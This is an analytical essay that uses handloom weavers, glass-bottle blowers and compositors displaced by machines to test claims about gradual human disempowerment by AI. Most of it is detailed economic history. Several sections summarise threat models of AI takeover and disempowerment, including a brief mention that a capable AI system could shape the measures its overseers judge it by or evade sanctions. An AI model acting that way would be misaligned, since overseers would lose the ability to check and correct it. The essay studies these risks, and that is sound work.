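# Skilled workers who understood the machines that displaced them, and what their cases show about AI disempowerment

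## Why do displaced craft workers matter to a dispute about AI?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. People who expect it give two reasons, often together. One is that people will stop understanding the systems that run their affairs, and the other is that those systems will stop needing people. Nobody can yet observe either process in full, but there are good records of skilled workers who lost income and standing to machines, some of whom understood the machines very well. They include handloom weavers, glass-bottle blowers and hand compositors, who set printing type letter by letter.

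Two American trades illustrate the puzzle. In February 1891 the printers' union in Indianapolis sent two members to New York to see typesetting machines at work. The most important was the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast a whole line of type in metal. According to the economist George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), the two men found operators setting an average of 3,000 ems an hour (an em is a unit for measuring type) and thought 4,000 possible. A compositor setting type by hand averaged 1,000 at most. The two men recommended that the union ask for pay by time instead of by the piece, and for a shorter day than hand compositors worked. Union printers took the jobs operating the machines, and by 1904 those in the largest cities earned somewhat more for eight hours than hand compositors had earned for ten.

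The bottle blowers had an equally well-informed witness in Robert J. Wheeler (1911), who wrote *The Passing of the Glass Blower* as a union member. He described the Owens Automatic, which sucked molten glass into a mould and blew it into a bottle with compressed air. He reprinted figures that put the labour cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at about $1.15 in a hand shop and 11 cents on a six-arm machine. He knew that the Owens company leased the machine only to large firms, and he saw that small factories could not save themselves by cutting wages further, because the company had promptly followed the last cut, of 20 per cent, by lowering its royalties by 37 per cent, and he expected it to do so again. The trade still lost its position, and Barnett estimated that at least half of the hand blowers working in 1907 had dropped into unskilled work by 1917.

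This pair of cases is only suggestive. The two trades differed in many ways besides the outcome, and the wage figures describe Linotype operators as a group, not the two men from Indianapolis. Wheeler also complained that his own union, though it had won its members high pay, had "failed to develop in them an understanding of economic conditions." A blower could therefore know the machine and still misjudge what it would do to him, so we have to establish what workers understood before asking whether understanding protects anyone.

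### Comprehension, leverage and the displacement of skill

A worker who faces a new machine can comprehend three things. The first is the device, or how the machine works. The second is the market, or what the machine will do to prices and the demand for labour. The third is the institutions, or who decides how an employer or a state will use the machine and how to influence them.

Wheeler's account of moulds and compressed air shows an understanding of the device. Dennis Hayes, president of the bottle blowers' union, understood something of the market. In 1904 he correctly judged that the Owens machine would make beer bottles very cheaply and endanger the jobs of 1,600 members. He also expected growth in other lines of glassware to absorb those men, and in 1905 he still believed that the machine could make only heavy bottles. Within ten years it was making light prescription bottles too.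 His understanding was partial, as is probably usual. Some Kansas printers understood an institution. Barnett reports that they used political influence to keep typesetting machines out of the State printing office for a time, which required knowing who made the decision and what would sway them.

The distinction matters because anyone who believes that understanding protects people can reply that the bottle blowers understood the wrong thing. That reply is fair if they specify the right thing beforehand. Otherwise no trade could count as evidence against their view, since they could always find some gap in the workers' knowledge afterwards.

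Leverage is the ability to get better terms because others would lose something if one withheld labour, consent or cooperation. Bottle blowers had plenty of it before the Owens machine. Their union stopped all glassmaking in July and August, when the factories were hottest, so manufacturers had to build up stock beforehand. According to Barnett, the manufacturers complained little because the rule applied to every union factory. Wheeler attributed the union's strength to the several years it took to learn the trade, and to the manufacturers being small, scattered and too competitive to combine. Comprehension and leverage overlap, because know-how that few people have gives them leverage for as long as employers need it.

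The last term, displacement of skill, is Barnett's own. It means the loss of the chance to sell an acquired skill at the rate it would have earned without the machine, whether or not the worker keeps a job. In 1906 hand blowers earned about seven dollars a day, while attendants on the Owens machine got 20 cents an hour. A blower who became an attendant and worked ten hours would have made two dollars, so he would have lost about five dollars a day while still working in the bottle industry. To value the whole loss, Barnett would add up that daily premium over unskilled pay for as long as the man could have expected to earn it, discounting the later years like any future income. Any figure for displacement is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what the skill would have earned without the machine.

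The argument about AI concerns influence rather than wages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over civilization's direction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), they might take away people's capacity to build a decent life (incapacitation), or humanity as a whole might lose its part in the decisions that shape society (disenfranchisement). A ruined craft worker had suffered something like incapacitation, but not disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, since other human beings still ran the factories and the government. The craft cases can test whether people who understand a change can use that understanding to get better terms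 from those who control it, which is only one part of the larger argument about AI.

### Two accounts of how people lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states give people much of what they want, however imperfectly. This happens partly because people vote, boycott and strike. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to a cause that nobody has to intend, which is that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A state that depends on educated workers, for example, has a reason to build schools. If AI does the work, that reason disappears. Deliberate acts lose force too, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines. On this leverage account, people lose influence mainly because the systems around them stop needing them.

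The same paper contains the comprehension account, which holds that people lose influence over AI-run systems mainly because they stop understanding them. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI labour may be too fast, too large-scale and too complex for people to oversee. They add that people might be unable to understand an AI-run economy at all, and so unable to make informed decisions about it or regulate it effectively. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by systems they "neither comprehend nor influence."

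Cattle lack both understanding and influence, so we can't learn from the comparison whether the first lack causes the second. The craft cases separate the two, since Wheeler had understanding without influence. Kulveit and colleagues, while making another point, give an example of influence without understanding. Someone who buys coffee knows almost nothing about the farmers, shippers and agronomists behind it. Her spending still helps steer the whole supply chain, and she has money to spend mainly because she can do useful work.

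An industrial farm cannot do without its cattle, but they have no leverage because they cannot withhold anything. Part of the reason is surely that they have no idea what the farm is for. Understanding may be part of what turns being needed into having leverage.

Rost (2026) gives a clear recent statement of the comprehension account in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that theories of government assume a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those they govern. Central banks illustrate how much depends on this parity. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. The questioning and the power of appointment still work even if the bank is secretive about its reasoning.

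Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role and concludes that these checks would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves. Rost assumes the gap in ability between the system and its overseers rather than predicting it. The argument also does not depend entirely on understanding, since a system able to evade any sanction would be out of control even if its overseers followed its reasoning perfectly.

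An earlier source is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as a fall in reported crimes, than the goals they actually have, such as a fall in crime. People will notice the difference and correct for it for a while with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. As the system becomes more complex, making these corrections becomes too hard for human reasoning and also has to be done by automated trial and error. The result, he writes, is that "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory." Bales similarly describes a world that AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens. But Christiano also describes human reasoning losing a competition against stronger kinds of reasoning, which sounds more like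 people being replaced than people failing to understand.

On the other side, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses almost entirely on usefulness. Drago and Laine argue that most people's power comes from their ability to do useful work, and they use oil states to show what happens when that work is no longer needed. A government that relies on oil revenue does not depend on taxing its citizens' labour, so it has little incentive to invest in their education. A government or company that relied on AI would be in the same position. By default, they conclude, "People's labor gives them less leverage than ever before." They recognise that not every oil state neglects its people. Their best case, which is useful here because it separates income from influence, is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can change anything.

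David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, summarized the leverage account in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening, but largely missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud offered this as an illustration in conversation, not as historical research. If he is right, good information and high standing together were not enough to secure much of that wealth.

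Wiblin objected that people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest and obstruct, which would also give them leverage. Duvenaud answered that governments would restrict civil liberties for that reason, and could do so because they would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work. His account is not purely about leverage, since he also fears that people will become figureheads of a machine economy they do not understand.

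On either account, the loss can happen before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a middle stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants skew the results away from what their users value, the users lose influence while they still have their jobs.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the problem is a lack of understanding, the remedies are tools for interpreting AI systems, disclosure, and education. If the problem is a lack of leverage, people might understand everything an AI system does and still be unable to change it. The remedy would then have to keep people necessary, which Drago and Laine hope to do by building AI that augments workers instead of replacing them, or give people some other leverage over whoever is in charge.

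### Four claims that the comprehension account might make

The statement that people will lose influence because they no longer understand can mean at least four things:

1. Understanding is sufficient for influence. Whoever understands a system can affect what it does.
2. Understanding is necessary for influence. Nobody can steer a system without understanding it.
3. The loss of understanding is the main cause of disempowerment, whatever else contributes.
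4. Restoring understanding would restore influence.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The craft cases challenge the sufficiency claim most, since a single trade that understood its situation and lost anyway would count against it. It therefore matters whether a trade understood only the device, or the market and the institutions as well. Rost, for one, does not make the sufficiency claim.

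Rost claims that people need understanding to keep their influence. Displaced workers who understood their machines cannot test that claim. People who kept their influence without understanding, like the buyer of coffee, would test it. Whether they count against it depends on how much understanding it requires. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an authority can be legitimate even if its subjects cannot follow its reasoning, provided that they can judge its record. On that reading, people need to understand results and can leave the workings to others. Rost worries that a sufficiently capable system could shape the measures by which people judge it.

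The claim that loss of understanding is the main cause of disempowerment is about how much it contributes compared with other causes. It could be true even if some people lose influence while they still understand and others keep it after they stop, just as smoking is the main cause of lung cancer although some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Trades in which understanding never lapsed can show that something else is able to strip people of influence, but not how large a part it will play with AI, where understanding may lapse as well.

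Only the restoration claim has practical consequences, and it does not follow from the others. Even if people lost influence because they stopped paying attention to how a system worked, by the time they caught up, those in charge might have rebuilt it to do without them. Rost also distinguishes opaque systems, which people lack the tools or permission to look inside, from systems that may be incomprehensible to humans even with full access. Restoration is possible only for opaque systems, and even then it can be hard. Rost's example is COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the workings as a trade secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 allowed judges to consult the program in sentencing, could not compel disclosure. Humans were capable of understanding the program, but the people it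 scored would first have needed leverage over the developer.

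## What happened to the handloom weavers?

Cotton handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but it had already more than halved by 1820, when the country still had about seventeen hand weavers for every power loom. Something besides the power loom was also pushing their pay down, and understanding the machine perfectly would not have protected them from that. Because the weavers are the usual example of a craft that a machine destroyed, we need to know how much of the damage the power loom did before asking what they knew about it.

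### Weaving by hand

A loom holds a set of parallel threads, called the warp, under tension. The weaver pressed a treadle to raise alternate warp threads and threw a shuttle carrying another thread, the weft, through the gap. He then pushed the new thread against the finished cloth with a frame hung from the top of the loom (Cottontown, *The Handloom Era Domestic Textile Production*). In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that a good weaver threw the shuttle 100 times a minute, but only for about two-thirds of his working time. He spent the rest setting up the loom and mending broken threads. That works out at about 12 yards a day of the plain cotton that cloth printers used.

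A "manufacturer" at this time was typically someone who gave yarn to weavers, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Most weavers worked at home, and the whole family took part. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes young children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and wives weaving between household chores. Weavers chose their own hours, and many took Monday off as well as Sunday.

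Some weavers had less freedom. Sydney Chapman notes in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) that a journeyman, who worked on another weaver's loom, got only about two-thirds of the price the manufacturer paid. A minority wove by hand in manufacturers' sheds. But it was fairly easy to move up. William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer who had started as a weaver, thought any careful young weaver could save enough to become a manufacturer too.

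The weavers' good years began with cheap yarn. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to about 300 around 1795. Nobody yet had a comparable machine for weaving, so manufacturers competed for people who could turn the yarn into cloth. In Allen's figures, the number of weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792. Radcliffe remembered people turning barns, cart-houses and lumber-rooms into loom-shops. He called the years from 1788 to 1803 "the golden age of this great trade" (reprinted by Fordham University).

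Historians date the weavers' golden age differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put it between about 1780 and 1800, when some accounts have weavers earning 40 shillings for a four-day week. Allen puts it between 1793 and 1817, because he measures weavers' earnings against building labourers' wages. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than that ratio would have given them, which would put them about a third above the labourers.

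Not every weaver prospered. A witness later told Parliament that in about 1793 muslin weavers wore top boots and ruffled shirts when they brought their work home. In the same year the Oldham diarist Rowbottom wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarser cloth, could hardly earn enough to live on. Chapman thought coarse weaving was already in trouble partly because people could learn it quickly and without special skill, so anyone who failed at finer work fell back on it.

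Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place, and in another say that the trade did not generally need much skill. Each description fits some of the weavers. Commissioners who studied them from 1839 sorted their work by whether it required strength, skill, both or neither. They found that weavers who needed both, or who had unusual skill, were still earning 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid sometimes earned 5 or 6. Plain weavers had earned good money in the 1790s mainly because there were too few of them. Bottle blowers had a more secure advantage, since their trade took several years to learn.

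### Why was the power loom worth inventing?

Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who designed the first power loom in the 1780s, had never seen a loom at work. In his account, which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, he reasoned that plain weaving consisted of only three successive movements, which a machine could easily repeat. His first loom took two men to work. He spent about £30,000 on the project and never made it profitable.

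Another serious obstacle, separate from those three movements, was dressing the warp, which meant coating it with flour paste. As long as workers did this on the loom, the machine had to keep stopping. In 1803 and 1804 Radcliffe patented machinery that dressed the warp beforehand, which the mechanic Thomas Johnson had helped him devise. William Horrocks, also of Stockport, had patented a better loom in 1802. Together, the two inventions allowed one person and an assistant to look after two looms.

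A power loom threw the shuttle itself, leaving its attendant to refill it and deal with broken threads. The machine and the factory clock set her pace. Nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women, with children to help them. As late as 1824, the only men factory owners usually hired for this work were the dressers who prepared the warp. The machine struck the shuttle with the same force every time, which made the cloth more even. Buyers liked this so much, Chapman reports, that dishonest manufacturers stamped "power-loom" on cloth from hand looms.

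Horrocks's early power loom averaged about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the day, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could run for longer hours with cheaper labour, but Allen argues that it could compete only because hand weavers' earnings were high. The price of a piece of cloth had to cover the yarn, the manufacturer's costs and the weaver's pay. With weavers earning what they did between 1800 and 1817, a standard 29-yard piece sold for about 300 pence (there were 12 pence in a shilling and 240 in a pound). A power loom was worth running if it could make the same piece for less. Faster looms made cheaper cloth, because much of the cost of machinery and labour stayed the same however much they wove. Allen calculates that, with the dressing machine, a power loom broke even at 33 passes a minute, just under what Horrocks's loom achieved.

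Allen then repeats the calculation without the golden age. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the piece would have sold for 245 pence and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Engineers did not reach that speed until just before Richard Roberts patented his improvements in 1822. Without the golden age, someone would have had to finance nearly twenty more years of development with nothing to sell, and he concludes that the invention "might never have happened."

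Allen's best evidence comes from Ulster. Linen manufacturers there had close links with Britain and could have used the cotton power loom with small changes, but in the 1840s they still relied on hand weavers, who were very cheap. After the Famine reduced the population and wages rose in the 1850s, manufacturers began to buy power looms. Allen acknowledges later research that found adoption was slow even then because the machines needed further adjustment.

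The argument has weak points. Allen counts the near match between 33 and 35 in its favour, but the 2016 version of Allen's paper put the break-even speed at 36 to 38, so the exact figure is not strong evidence. (In both versions, the break-even speed would have been roughly twice as high without the boom.) The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann argued that hand weaving could still compete in some cloth in the mid-1830s, although he assumed one loom per factory weaver and Allen assumes two. High earnings also explain the invention of the power loom less well than its later development, because in Allen's series weavers earned about the same as labourers in the late 1780s, when Cartwright was taking out patents. The problem then was a surplus of yarn and a shortage of weavers.

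In Allen's account, the shortage of weavers gave them the leverage to charge high prices, but those prices also gave manufacturers a reason to invest in replacing them.

### How far did earnings fall?

Most of the figures for earnings and employment come from series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. The counts of power looms come from parliamentary reports.

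| Year | Hand weaver's weekly earnings (pence) | Hand weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75 | 240,000 | 55,500 (in 1829) |
| 1833 | – | 213,000 | about 100,000 |

Cotton factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, so a hand weaver went from earning twice as much as a factory worker to earning a fifth less. Hand weavers' jobs lasted long after their pay had fallen, with 135,000 weavers still working in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850, but only 3,000 by 1862. Allen's earlier version calculates that by mid-century a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

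In 1835, a House of Commons select committee measured the weavers' loss by how much food a week's wages could buy. Between 1797 and 1804, a weaver earning nearly 27 shillings a week could buy either 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat. The committee averaged these four amounts and got 281 pounds. The average fell to 108 pounds by 1818–25 in Chapman's copy of the table (Acemoglu and Johnson give 103), and to 83 by 1832–34.

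Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* (1835) records John Maxwell, the MP who took up the weavers' cause, telling the Commons that the weaver of 1797 could buy 281 pounds of food, an average across several foods. Potatoes make up nearly three-quarters of that average, so it mostly tracks the price of potatoes. Potatoes were also much of what the weavers ended up eating. According to a statement in Hansard from an 1833 debate, one family of five made half a pound of mutton fat last for five meals, and ate potatoes for dinner and thin porridge for breakfast and supper.

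The data have other weaknesses:

- Manufacturers paid by the piece, and output varied a great deal from one weaver to another. The people who collected the figures usually recorded what a "good" or an "ordinary" weaver earned, which is not an average.
- Hours changed. If weavers worked four days a week in the golden age and six days of 14 to 16 hours in the 1830s, as some accounts suggest, their pay per hour fell much further than their weekly earnings.
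- Parliament collected much of the evidence because weavers had petitioned for help, so witnesses had a motive to exaggerate. Accounts by people with no sympathy for them point the same way, however.
- The number of weavers is an estimate. Wood's series stays at exactly 240,000 from 1820 to 1831, and his figure for 1788 is higher than Allen's for 1792.

### Most of the fall came before most of the machines

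Between 1806 and 1830, a hand weaver's weekly earnings fell by 165 pence, and 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820. The 14,150 power looms in 1820 could have woven at most about a tenth as much cloth as the hand weavers, based on Allen's figures for speed and working hours.

The prices paid for weaving particular cloths suggest that the decline began even earlier. In a series reproduced by Chapman, the price for weaving a piece of one kind of cambric, a fine cotton, fell from 31s. 6d. in 1800 to an average of 22s. in 1810 and 12s. in 1820. Hardly anyone owned a power loom during the first drop, which was 30 per cent. Chapman doubted that the machine was a serious competitor anywhere before 1812, and in Oldham weavers began to feel its effect only in 1818 or 1820. In 1819, around when the economist David Ricardo was changing his mind about machinery, John Kennedy wrote in a paper on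 the cotton trade that nobody could yet be sure the saving in labour covered the cost of the machines. The Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom (1827) described the change from hand to power as still "in gradual but certain progress."

Much of the early damage must have had another cause, most likely how easy the trade was to enter. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), describe work that people could learn easily and do at home with little equipment. Thousands took it up, including many former spinners. The number of weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820 while their earnings were collapsing.

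Falling rates may then have made the glut worse. A weaver who was paid less per piece had to weave more pieces to live, and Gillon, an MP who spoke for the weavers in 1835, complained that their long hours were overstocking the market. Easy entry may also explain why the coarse weavers, whose work was easiest to learn, were in trouble before the others, by the 1790s.

The slumps after the Napoleonic Wars account for the sharpest drops in weavers' earnings. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 24 in 1817. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* estimates that another depression, from late 1825 to August 1827, left perhaps half to three-quarters of handloom weavers short of work or without any. But other trades went through the same slumps and suffered less. The Colne family's weekly earnings rose to 29 shillings in 1818 but had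 fallen to 12 by 1833.

Thompson put more weight on power and law. As Acemoglu and Johnson summarise him, the factory system shifted power towards employers, and the government helped by stopping workers from bargaining collectively. Parliament did little for the weavers. In 1808 it refused them a legal minimum wage. Bolton's leading manufacturers generally wanted one, according to evidence in an older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*. A minimum wage might have restrained the many small masters who would sell at any price to stay in business. But it would not have created work for a growing number of weavers, and by Allen's calculations it would have kept cloth expensive enough for slow power looms to be profitable.

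In 1814 Parliament also repealed the old apprenticeship rules. The number of cotton weavers had nearly doubled in the previous twenty-five years, so the rules can't have been keeping many people out. The effect of the bans on combining to raise wages is harder to judge. Weavers went on strike in 1808 and 1818 despite the bans, while the authorities let employers agree not to hire one another's workers. After Parliament lifted the bans in 1824, the Colne family's earnings still fell by more than a third over the next nine years. But power looms were spreading fast by then, so we don't know what free bargaining might have achieved earlier.

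The machine mattered much more from the 1820s. On Allen's figures, a factory weaver minding two of Roberts's looms could make roughly four times as much cloth as a hand weaver, the same ratio Maxwell gave the Commons. The historian David Landes put it as high as fifteen. Manufacturers also liked the machines because a factory owner could promise a delivery date, while an employer of cottage weavers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, could be two or three weeks out in guessing when all the cloth would come back.

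Even a small number of power looms could also have kept the hand weavers' wages from recovering. By about 1820, power looms could nearly compete with hand weavers earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage. If trade revived and weavers asked for much more than that, manufacturers could buy power looms instead, and Maxwell told the Commons that this happened whenever wages rose. Power looms probably did not start the fall in wages, but they made it permanent and then eliminated the jobs as well. Barnett's definition of displacement of skill covers only what workers lose because of the machine, so it would exclude much of what the weavers had lost by 1820.

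Historians also disagree about when the trade ended. Thompson thought it died out because old weavers had no successors and poverty killed others early, but according to the Open University's account, later research has dated its disappearance later. In *The Last Shift*, Geoffrey Timmins (1993) traces the decline in Lancashire in the context of research showing that few industries had adopted steam power by 1850. Chapman had already found hand weavers making some kinds of cloth well into the second half of the century. A later end to the trade makes it harder to explain the weavers' poverty simply by machines taking their work.

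### Why did weavers stay?

Landes thought weavers kept to the handloom out of obstinacy, because they would not trade their independence for better pay under factory discipline. Some certainly felt that way. Chapman reports that they objected to fixed hours and looked down even on people who worked hand looms in a shed. Thompson wrote that the power-loom sheds "were resisted until poverty broke down all defences."

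But most had nowhere better to go. Cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, while the number of hand weavers grew by 56,000. Bythell found that weavers were slow to leave the trade until factory work expanded in the 1820s, and even then jobs in the new weaving sheds went mostly to women and children. Chapman thought this was partly because of the men's own attitude. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many workers and that unions in other trades were keeping weavers out. Some weavers could not even switch to another cloth, because they could not spare a few days to learn the work or 20 shillings to refit their looms. Others owed money to their employers and could not leave.

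It is hard to tell whether weavers stayed at their hand looms by choice or necessity, but the wage figures help a little. In 1820 a man who stayed earned about 25 pence a week less than the average factory worker, and he might reasonably have accepted that to keep his independence. By 1830 the gap was far larger, and his income barely fed him.

The weavers had been independent. Guest, an earlier writer whom Chapman cites, thought they had been self-reliant because they sold their cloth rather than their labour, which made them businessmen rather than servants. Early factories had a reputation as workhouses for pauper children. Thompson wrote that a weaver who entered a factory stopped being "a self-motivated man, however poor" and became a servant, or a "hand."

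Those who stayed at home lost their standing in other ways. Many stopped going to church because they had only rags to wear. Among the weavers who also kept small farms, many of the poorest were too proud and ashamed to ask the parish for relief, and some in remote places went unnoticed until they were close to death. Many weavers sold the yarn manufacturers had entrusted to them, which disgraced the whole trade. In 1825 weavers in Preston offered to work with their employers to stop this. The employers discouraged the idea, and Chapman supposed they feared a combination of weavers more than the theft.

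## How well did the weavers understand the power loom and its effects?

Weavers who petitioned Parliament, led unions or gave evidence knew a good deal about the power loom and even more about their employers. They were probably better informed than most of the 200,000 or so handloom weavers. Many of the best records come from Scotland. Murray's *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850* (1976) found that more of the weavers there were skilled, and that they were better educated than weavers elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

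The parliamentary evidence may not always show what the weavers themselves thought. John Maxwell, who chaired the committee of 1834, was already the weavers' champion. According to Hansard, Charles Poulett Thomson, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1835 that the three volumes of evidence might have had some effect if the questions had been shorter and the answers longer. He was mocking a plan he opposed, but his criticism was fair, because a witness who agrees with a long question may be giving the questioner's theory instead of his own.

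### The device

A power loom opened the warp, sent the shuttle through and beat in the new thread, as a hand weaver did, but it ran on steam or water power. A hand weaver could therefore recognise it as a version of his own loom, though he had no particular reason to know about the engine and gearing that drove it.

Cartwright, who invented the power loom, began without understanding weaving. In his account, which Guest reprinted in *The Steam Loom* (1823), the warp of his first loom stood upright, and the part that beat the thread into place fell with a force of at least 56 pounds. He patented the loom in 1785, then went to see how weavers worked, and had redesigned it by 1787. People from the trade made several of the later improvements. Radcliffe, who patented the dressing machinery, and James Bullough, who helped design the more automatic looms of the 1840s, had both been weavers.

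Weavers who spoke to Parliament talked mostly about prices and taxes, so we have to infer much of what they thought the power loom could not do from the work they took up to escape it. Murray reports that some plain weavers moved into fancy fabrics, and that after 1840 the power loom drove the remaining weavers into the most intricate work. Experts would have agreed with the move into fancy fabrics, because in 1840, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, it was still doubtful whether any machine could ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls.

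Seventeen years earlier, Guest, who was writing a history of the cotton trade, had been bolder and expected power looms to replace the hand loom in Britain entirely. He reported that they were mainly weaving shirtings and cloth for printing, but also some cambrics, quiltings, silks and fine woollens. People who thought the machine's limits were permanent therefore had some warning that it could overcome them.

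### The market

The select committee of 1835 gave five causes for the weavers' distress: machinery, wartime taxation, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign competitors, and competition among manufacturers working for low profits. The weavers also had several explanations, some of which did not involve machines.

*Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, a German work on English social history, reprints a short history of the Belfast trade that a witness gave the committee in 1834. The history never mentions the power loom. According to it, masters began giving light work new names in 1792 as a pretext for paying less. The weavers stopped work and won an agreement on prices, which held for six years. Then small manufacturers multiplied, and each found some new way to cut the price of weaving. From 1811 to 1814 one of them, Johnson,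 fought to reduce wages. Someone blew up his house, and the authorities hanged two weavers. Every later agreement failed, and the history's author concluded that uniform wages were impossible "unless by a compulsory law."

This explains the early fall in pay better than blaming the machine would have, because most of the fall came before there were many power looms.

A witness from Paisley attributed the repeated failure of voluntary agreements to what economists would now call a collective action problem. In evidence also reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, he described the town's tables of prices, which set the pay for each kind of work. Weavers gained from the tables, while manufacturers generally admitted that the tables did them no harm but had less reason to defend them. Nothing bound a manufacturer who chose to pay less, so the weavers had to make all the complaints,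 which irritated their employers.

The Paisley tables had worked well so far. The witness thought there were nearly 200 manufacturers in the town. Only ten had held out against the list, and all ten had since joined. One large silk-gauze manufacturer told the witness that he would like the table to have legal force. But Paisley was a favourable case, because much of its work was fancy weaving that power looms could not yet do. The oldest table had also been running for less than four years. Murray found that the Scottish unions that enforced such tables lost their power in the slump of 1837.

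The weavers wanted Parliament to make such agreements binding through local wage boards, which they called boards of trade. People outside the trade also supported the idea. Hansard for March 1834 records three petitions from Bolton, one with 10,000 signatures, another from the magistrates and clergy, and a third from 45 manufacturers. John Fielden, an MP and large cotton manufacturer, told the committee that his plan followed the same principle as the Bolton plan. Under a draft bill, the government would send forms to an official in every parish with handloom weavers, as a first step towards setting a minimum rate for all manufacturers.

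The MP John Bowring, a free trader, made the best case against this. He argued that a starving weaver would take nine shillings whatever rate the table set, and that manufacturers could always evade it by changing the length or quality of the cloth. If the law did work, it would encourage manufacturers to buy power looms.

Murray reports that at least some weavers feared a successful union would lead to more weaving by power. Scottish weavers' unions also campaigned for a tax on power looms. A minimum wage and a tax make more sense together, since the tax would have offset the advantage that the minimum wage gave to the machine. Bowring conceded that the committee members who wanted to tax machinery as well as regulate wages were at least consistent, but the committee as a whole recommended only the wage regulation.

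Maxwell had raised the idea of a tax in a June 1820 speech recorded by Hansard, saying that a power loom competed with the weaver but consumed none of the taxed goods that the weaver had to buy. A weaver quoted in the official reports of 1840, in a passage that *The Industrial Revolution* reprints, argued that the power loom should pay as much tax as he did, which would give hand weavers "some chance of competing." Like Bowring, he also opposed the duties that protected landowners by raising the price of corn and other food, "even to an egg."

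A rough calculation suggests that the tax had some merit. Maxwell cited an estimate that taxes took a third of the income of the productive classes, which would be 22 pence for a weaver earning 5s. 6d. a week. Guest thought that one young attendant with two power looms could weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. To tax the cloth equally, the government would have had to charge about 77 pence a week for each attendant, more than half of what an average cotton factory worker earned in 1820. That might well have slowed the spread of the machines. A charge of 22 pence per loom would have had much less effect.

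But neither measure would have helped sell British cloth abroad, and cotton goods made up 42 per cent of the country's exports by 1814–16. Bowring reminded the Commons what had happened to the hand weavers of Dacca, in Bengal. The East India Company had once received six to eight million pieces of Indian cotton cloth a year, and the trade had almost ceased because British cloth was cheaper. He said no law on wages could have saved the Dacca weavers.

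### How did the weavers compare with Ricardo?

David Ricardo, the leading economist in Britain, was for several years more wrong about machinery than the weavers were. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, he told the economist John Barton in 1817 that no new machine entirely did away with human labour. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. When Maxwell asked for a committee on the weavers' distress in 1820, Ricardo spoke against it, saying that government interference would only do harm and that Maxwell's principles violated the sacredness of property.

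David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821. In a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error." His example was a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries. The capitalist consumes the £2,000 profit and spends the rest on wages again. One year he has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages the next year. He is no poorer, because he owns the machine, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

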